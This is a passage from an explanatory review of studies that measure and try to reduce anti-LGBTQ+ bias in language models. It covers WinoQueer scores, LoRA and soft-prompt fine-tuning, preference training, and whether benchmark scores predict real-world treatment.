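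The study shows the gains for each identity only in a chart. The gains were largest for stereotypes about LGBTQ+ people in general and much smaller for nonbinary and asexual people, the two groups with the highest initial scores. For nonbinary people, the news produced larger gains than the tweets.

Because the tweets worked better overall, the researchers conclude that a community's own words are especially valuable. That may be right, but they found the tweets through hashtags (many from campaigns against anti-trans bills) rather than by checking who had written them. Tweets also differ from news articles in style and in how openly they take sides.

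Morch and Braun (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Anti-LGBTQ Biases in German and Multilingual Language Models*, tried the same approach in German. They fine-tuned eight models on posts from queer-friendly servers of the social network Mastodon and articles from a left-wing newspaper, 4.9 million words in all. They then tested the models on a translation of WinoQueer and on new pairs from a survey of 103 queer German speakers. Averaged over all identities, the score fell by only 1.3 points on the translated pairs and by about 10 on the new ones. These are the scores for transgender people in four of the models, before and after training:

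| Model | Translated pairs | Pairs from the German survey |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 96.2 → 39.5 | 59.7 → 67.8 |
| GPT-2 | 11.8 → 51.0 | 58.1 → 42.0 |
| OPT | 41.4 → 53.4 | 79.0 → 14.5 |
| German BERT | 89.4 → 90.3 | 93.5 → 93.5 |

In the first three models, the same training moved the two scores in opposite directions. The survey supplied few pairs about transgender people, so those scores change easily, and GPT-2 and OPT learned mainly from English. Even so, a developer who ran only one of the tests could have drawn the wrong conclusion. GPT-2's rise on the translated pairs also counts as a 39-point increase in bias, although it brought the score almost exactly to 50.

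### Retraining a tiny part of a model

Retraining all of a model's billions of weights takes a lot of computing power. Menke and Hagendorff (2025), in *PRIDE*, tested two less demanding methods on Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B.

Most of a model's weights sit in large tables of numbers called matrices. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves an original matrix *W* as it is and trains two thin matrices, *A* and *B*, whose product it adds:

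$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Menke and Hagendorff set *r* to 8 and α to 16, so the addition can shift the matrix's output in only eight independent directions. If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers, while *A* and *B* together contain 65,536, or 0.4% as many. They trained about 0.04% of each model's weights, so they presumably added such pairs to only some of the matrices.

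Soft-prompt tuning changes the model's input and leaves its weights unchanged. A model converts each token of a prompt into a list of numbers, and this method puts ten extra lists in front. Training adjusts the numbers in those ten lists directly, so they don't have to match any real words.

The team wanted to train on both WinoQueer collections, tweets and news articles, but couldn't recover the tweets because Twitter had closed its research access in 2023. They were able to download 91,805 of the 169,298 news articles they had addresses for, which gave 3.1 million sentences. Training took about 25 hours on four powerful graphics processors.

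They also added terms such as "enby" (slang for a nonbinary person) to the test. Before training, the scores for gender terms went as high as 98.9, for "gender-fluid" in Mistral. These are some of the scores before and after LoRA:

| Term | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| transgender | 80.5 → 84.7 | 95.7 → 61.0 | 85.5 → 36.2 |
| non-binary | 84.0 → 56.0 | 92.3 → 36.7 | 95.1 → 13.5 |
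| gender-fluid | 83.7 → 50.5 | 98.9 → 56.2 | 95.3 → 31.9 |
| enby | 74.9 → 69.5 | 95.6 → 13.0 | 70.7 → 41.1 |
| Average distance from 50, all seven gender terms | 26.5 → 13.0 | 39.0 → 13.0 | 28.2 → 27.0 |

(Menke and Hagendorff describe scores above 50 as a preference for the sentence about the majority group, which reverses WinoQueer's definition. They still call such scores anti-queer bias, so this is probably a slip.)

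The average score for gender terms fell by nearly 40 points, which the team present as a large gain in fairness. That is mostly true for Llama and Mistral, at least on this test, but Gemma ended up almost as far below 50 as it had started above it. Gemma still easily passes the team's significance test, which checks whether scores fell, not whether they moved closer to 50. The team acknowledge the overcorrection and suggest that better training settings might reduce it.

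LoRA worsened Llama's score for "transgender", but the soft prompt, which the researchers dismiss as ineffective, lowered it from 80.5 to 68.2. The soft prompt's effects elsewhere were small or inconsistent, so the drop may be due to chance.

Menke and Hagendorff also report that the share of "neutral" results on gender terms rose from 0.01% to 33% in Mistral but stayed below 1% in the other two models. They don't explain how close two scores must be to count as neutral. If neutral results count as non-stereotypical in the bias score, Mistral's overall 44.1 is misleading, because the model would still have favoured the stereotype about queer people in about 66% of the other pairs. So many neutral results in just one of three models could also be a sign that training had damaged it.

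Training on news might lower these scores without making a model less prejudiced. After three million sentences of news, a model assigns more probability to newspaper language about courts and legislatures in sentences about transgender people. It may then assign less to any other sentence about them, including harmless ones such as "Transgender people like soup". Journalists seldom write "cisgender", so sentences about cisgender people would change less. This difference would lower the score for every stereotype and could explain why Gemma overshot. Rerunning the test with harmless phrases, or training a control copy on news about something else, would show whether this happened. Neither Menke and Hagendorff nor the WinoQueer researchers report doing either.

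### Effects outside the test

Menke and Hagendorff didn't test whether retraining made their models worse at general tasks, such as summarising an article or following an instruction. They also didn't examine what the models write about transgender people in response to open-ended prompts.

Other studies suggest that models usually keep their general abilities after this sort of training. In *Towards WinoQueer* (2022), a pilot for the benchmark, Felkner, Jang and colleagues fine-tuned four models on news and tweets about queer people, then tested them on working out which words in a text refer to the same thing. The largest drop was 1.8 points, from 74.1 to 72.3. But the models had been slightly less accurate with "she" than with "he", and in most cases that gap grew a little after fine-tuning. *Bias Testing and Mitigation in Black Box LLMs using Metamorphic Relations* (2025) reports that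 fine-tuning three models to reduce bias changed their results on ordinary questions by no more than 1%.

Fine-tuning can have a side effect on gender that a test of general ability misses. Bartl and Leavy (2024), in *From 'Showgirls' to 'Performers'*, fine-tuned models on English text in which they had replaced gendered nouns with neutral ones, and "he" and "she" with "they". The models then stereotyped less and produced less harmful text after prompts about LGBTQ+ people. *Adapting Psycholinguistic Research for LLMs* (2025) later tested Bartl and Leavy's GPT-2 models. These models now favoured "they" even when the sentence had already made the person's gender clear, and still favoured masculine words after neutral nouns. This training can therefore cause the same error as an instruction to call everyone "they".

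### Preference training

News and tweets teach a model what people write. Preference training teaches it which of two answers people like better, and developers rely on it to make chatbots helpful and polite. One common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), adjusts the model to reduce this quantity for each pair of answers:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_r)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r)}\right]\right)$$

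Here $y_c$ is the preferred answer and $y_r$ the rejected one, π is the probability the model now assigns to an answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability it assigned before this stage of training. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. The quantity shrinks when training raises the preferred answer's probability by a larger factor than the rejected one's.

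In 2024, Ovalle and colleagues compared small models and found that the usual two stages of training (example answers, then preferences) left transgender and nonbinary people with a worse share of negative portrayals in three models out of four. They also sampled continuations that had been neutral before preference training and were far more negative after it. Depending on the model, 11% to 27% of these had moved towards hardship, 4% to 32% towards social rejection and 4% to 27% towards sexual content. In one, a bigender character who had been describing a slow transition became someone "afraid that if her bosses find out they will fire her". The sexual content is harder to excuse than a line like this, which is sad rather than hostile.

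The training data may be one cause of the bias. The three preference datasets contained only about 1,300 examples with terms such as "transgender" or "non binary". Most came from Reddit, including arguments over transgender athletes from a forum where people ask others to challenge their views. Another dataset includes insults so that the model can learn to refuse them. When developers reuse such data for the example-answer stage, they train the model on only the preferred replies, with nothing to contrast them with. Ovalle and colleagues think this may strengthen the bias, but they didn't test it.

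They also used WinoQueer pairs to measure what preference training had added. For each sentence, they calculated how much the training had raised its probability. If it made a stereotype about transgender people four times as likely and the same stereotype about cisgender people twice as likely, the pair counted against transgender people. Across eight trained models, 50.7% to 91.5% of the pairs counted against transgender people, and only one model was close to 50%. Unlike WinoQueer's own score, this calculation includes the identity word, so training that simply made the word "transgender" more likely would also produce a high rate. Pairs with friendly sentences would be needed to rule that out.

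Developers could easily have missed all this. Ovalle and colleagues reviewed the public documentation of 15 leading model families and found that the bias benchmarks in it covered men and women thoroughly but gender-diverse people very little.

Later work shows that preference training can reduce gender bias when the data target it. *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (2025) trained three models on 8,000 dialogues, each with a less biased and a more biased reply. Bias fell in every setting, even when the researchers added stereotyped documents to the prompt. The published results don't include separate scores for transgender people.

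Two other follow-ups, both about men and women, are less encouraging. Sivakumar and colleagues found that instruction tuning reduced bias somewhat, but the scores before and after tuning had a correlation above 0.98 in Mistral and Falcon models. Like the prompting they tested, the tuning mostly preserved the pattern of bias. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tested five reward models, which grade answers in some kinds of preference training. The direction of gender bias varied among the models, and two measures of that bias ranked them inconsistently.

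No one appears to have repeated Ovalle and colleagues' before-and-after comparison on a current chatbot. Outsiders mostly can't, because companies rarely release the version from before the training.

### Whether retraining can work

Menke and Hagendorff argue for wider use of methods like theirs because they need so little computing. A day of training on four processors moved some scores by more than 50 points. *Debias It Yourself* (2026) reports that training Llama 3.1 8B against gender bias also reduced biases the training hadn't covered, so the model had learned more than the answers to a list of gender questions. These results are good evidence that a little training can change a model's preferences a lot, but weaker evidence that developers can control the change, given what happened to Gemma and to Llama's score for "transgender".

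Sceptics reply that sentence pairs capture only a surface preference. As with Hirsch and colleagues' word associations, a model may have learned from reports of prejudice that some people dislike transgender people for "faking their identity". A moderation model needs that knowledge to recognise abuse, but it would count as bias on WinoQueer. The objection is weaker for templates that state the stereotype outright, but the total score doesn't separate these from the rest.

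Another objection is that language changes faster than training sets. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) calls a version of this problem "preference drift" and describes a method that gives recent judgments more weight. Retraining takes only a day, so the bottleneck is finding suitable text and people to judge it. By the time Menke and Hagendorff needed the 2023 collections, they could no longer get the tweets, and nearly half of the articles had disappeared or had restricted access. Stereotypes also vary by place. For *WinoQueer-NL*, Dutch reviewers found no natural translation for "groomers". Survey respondents rejected 26 of 171 translated stereotypes as irrelevant in the Netherlands and supplied 22 new ones.

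How much a model needs current vocabulary depends on the task. A model that moderates content has to keep up with slang, and updating a definition in its prompt is easier than updating its weights. A model doesn't need to know new terms to copy the pronouns stated in a text, and the best models in Tang et al.'s test already did this with pronouns as rare as "xe".

The hardest objection to answer is that there is no agreed target. A score of 50, meaning an even split, is only a convention, and WinoQueer says that the meaning of a lower score is not yet well defined. For some pairs, an even split isn't sensible. One sentence describes Lee as "faking being trans to be with women", which logically means Lee is cisgender, so a model that understands the sentence should favor that reading. For open policy questions, the target depends on what counts as neutral, which is disputed.

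Some training targets are much less controversial. A model shouldn't warn a transgender man about his sperm count, rank two patients with equally urgent symptoms by gender identity, or change the pronouns in someone's email without saying so. Developers could build training examples from cases like these and leave out the disputed ones. The studies here mostly trained models on whatever text about queer people was available, so they didn't test this narrower approach.

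### What a good score predicts

A lower WinoQueer score would be worth having, even without an agreed target, if it meant better treatment in real use, but older research gives little reason to assume that it does. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) compared bias in models' internal word associations with bias in their task performance, and found a positive link only in very restricted settings. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) found that CrowS-Pairs, the test whose scoring method WinoQueer borrows, tracked bias in an occupation-sorting task less well than some other measures did. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) found that an internal measure closely followed task bias when calculated on the same data, but explained only 2.5% of the variation when calculated on different data. All three papers used older models and mainly compared men with women.

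*Agree to Disagree?* (Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of measuring misgendering, including misgendering of nonbinary people. It adapted three tests so that six models could complete each one either by ranking ready-made sentences with different pronouns or by writing freely. For the same person and pronoun, the two methods gave conflicting results 20.2% of the time overall and 24.2% of the time for "xe".

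Most of the agreement on four cases out of five can arise by chance. If a model uses the right pronoun 90% of the time in each version, and its mistakes in one are unrelated to its mistakes in the other, the versions will still agree on 82% of cases. A correlation accounts for this chance agreement. On the MISGENDERED items, the correlation between the two versions was at most 0.18 for any model and pronoun, and nearly always below 0.08. Whether a model ranked the right pronoun first for an item therefore did almost nothing to predict whether it would use that pronoun when writing.

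Subramonian and colleagues also read 2,400 of the generated texts. Some avoided pronouns, and some commented on the pronouns instead of using them. Others added gendered words, which a pronoun count can't detect. For example, it would miss the word "actress" in a biography that uses "they" throughout.

Ovalle and colleagues' results show a similar conflict. In three of their four models, training on example answers before preferences made the final stage favour stereotypes about transgender and nonbinary people less often, as measured with sentence pairs. The same change widened the gap in negative portrayals when the models wrote freely. These results can differ because the sentence pairs measured only what the final stage had added, while the free writing reflected all the training. Someone choosing a training method from the sentence pairs alone would therefore have picked the one that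 produced worse text.

Different tests of writing can also give conflicting results. Claude Sonnet 4 handled neopronouns well in Tang et al.'s fill-in-the-blank test. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) found that larger and more carefully trained models handle pronouns better, but that most still tend to replace neopronouns with "he" or "she". Claude 4 often "corrected" a pronoun to match the gender it had inferred for the person.

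It is still unknown whether WinoQueer scores predict anything about finished chatbots, and *WinoQueer-NL* lists a version of this question as future work. Researchers would need to test models with different scores on a few ordinary tasks, such as summarising an article about a nonbinary councillor or scheduling two patients. Until someone does that, a score of 98 for one identity is a good reason to examine how a model treats those people, but a score of 50 doesn't show that the examination is unnecessary.
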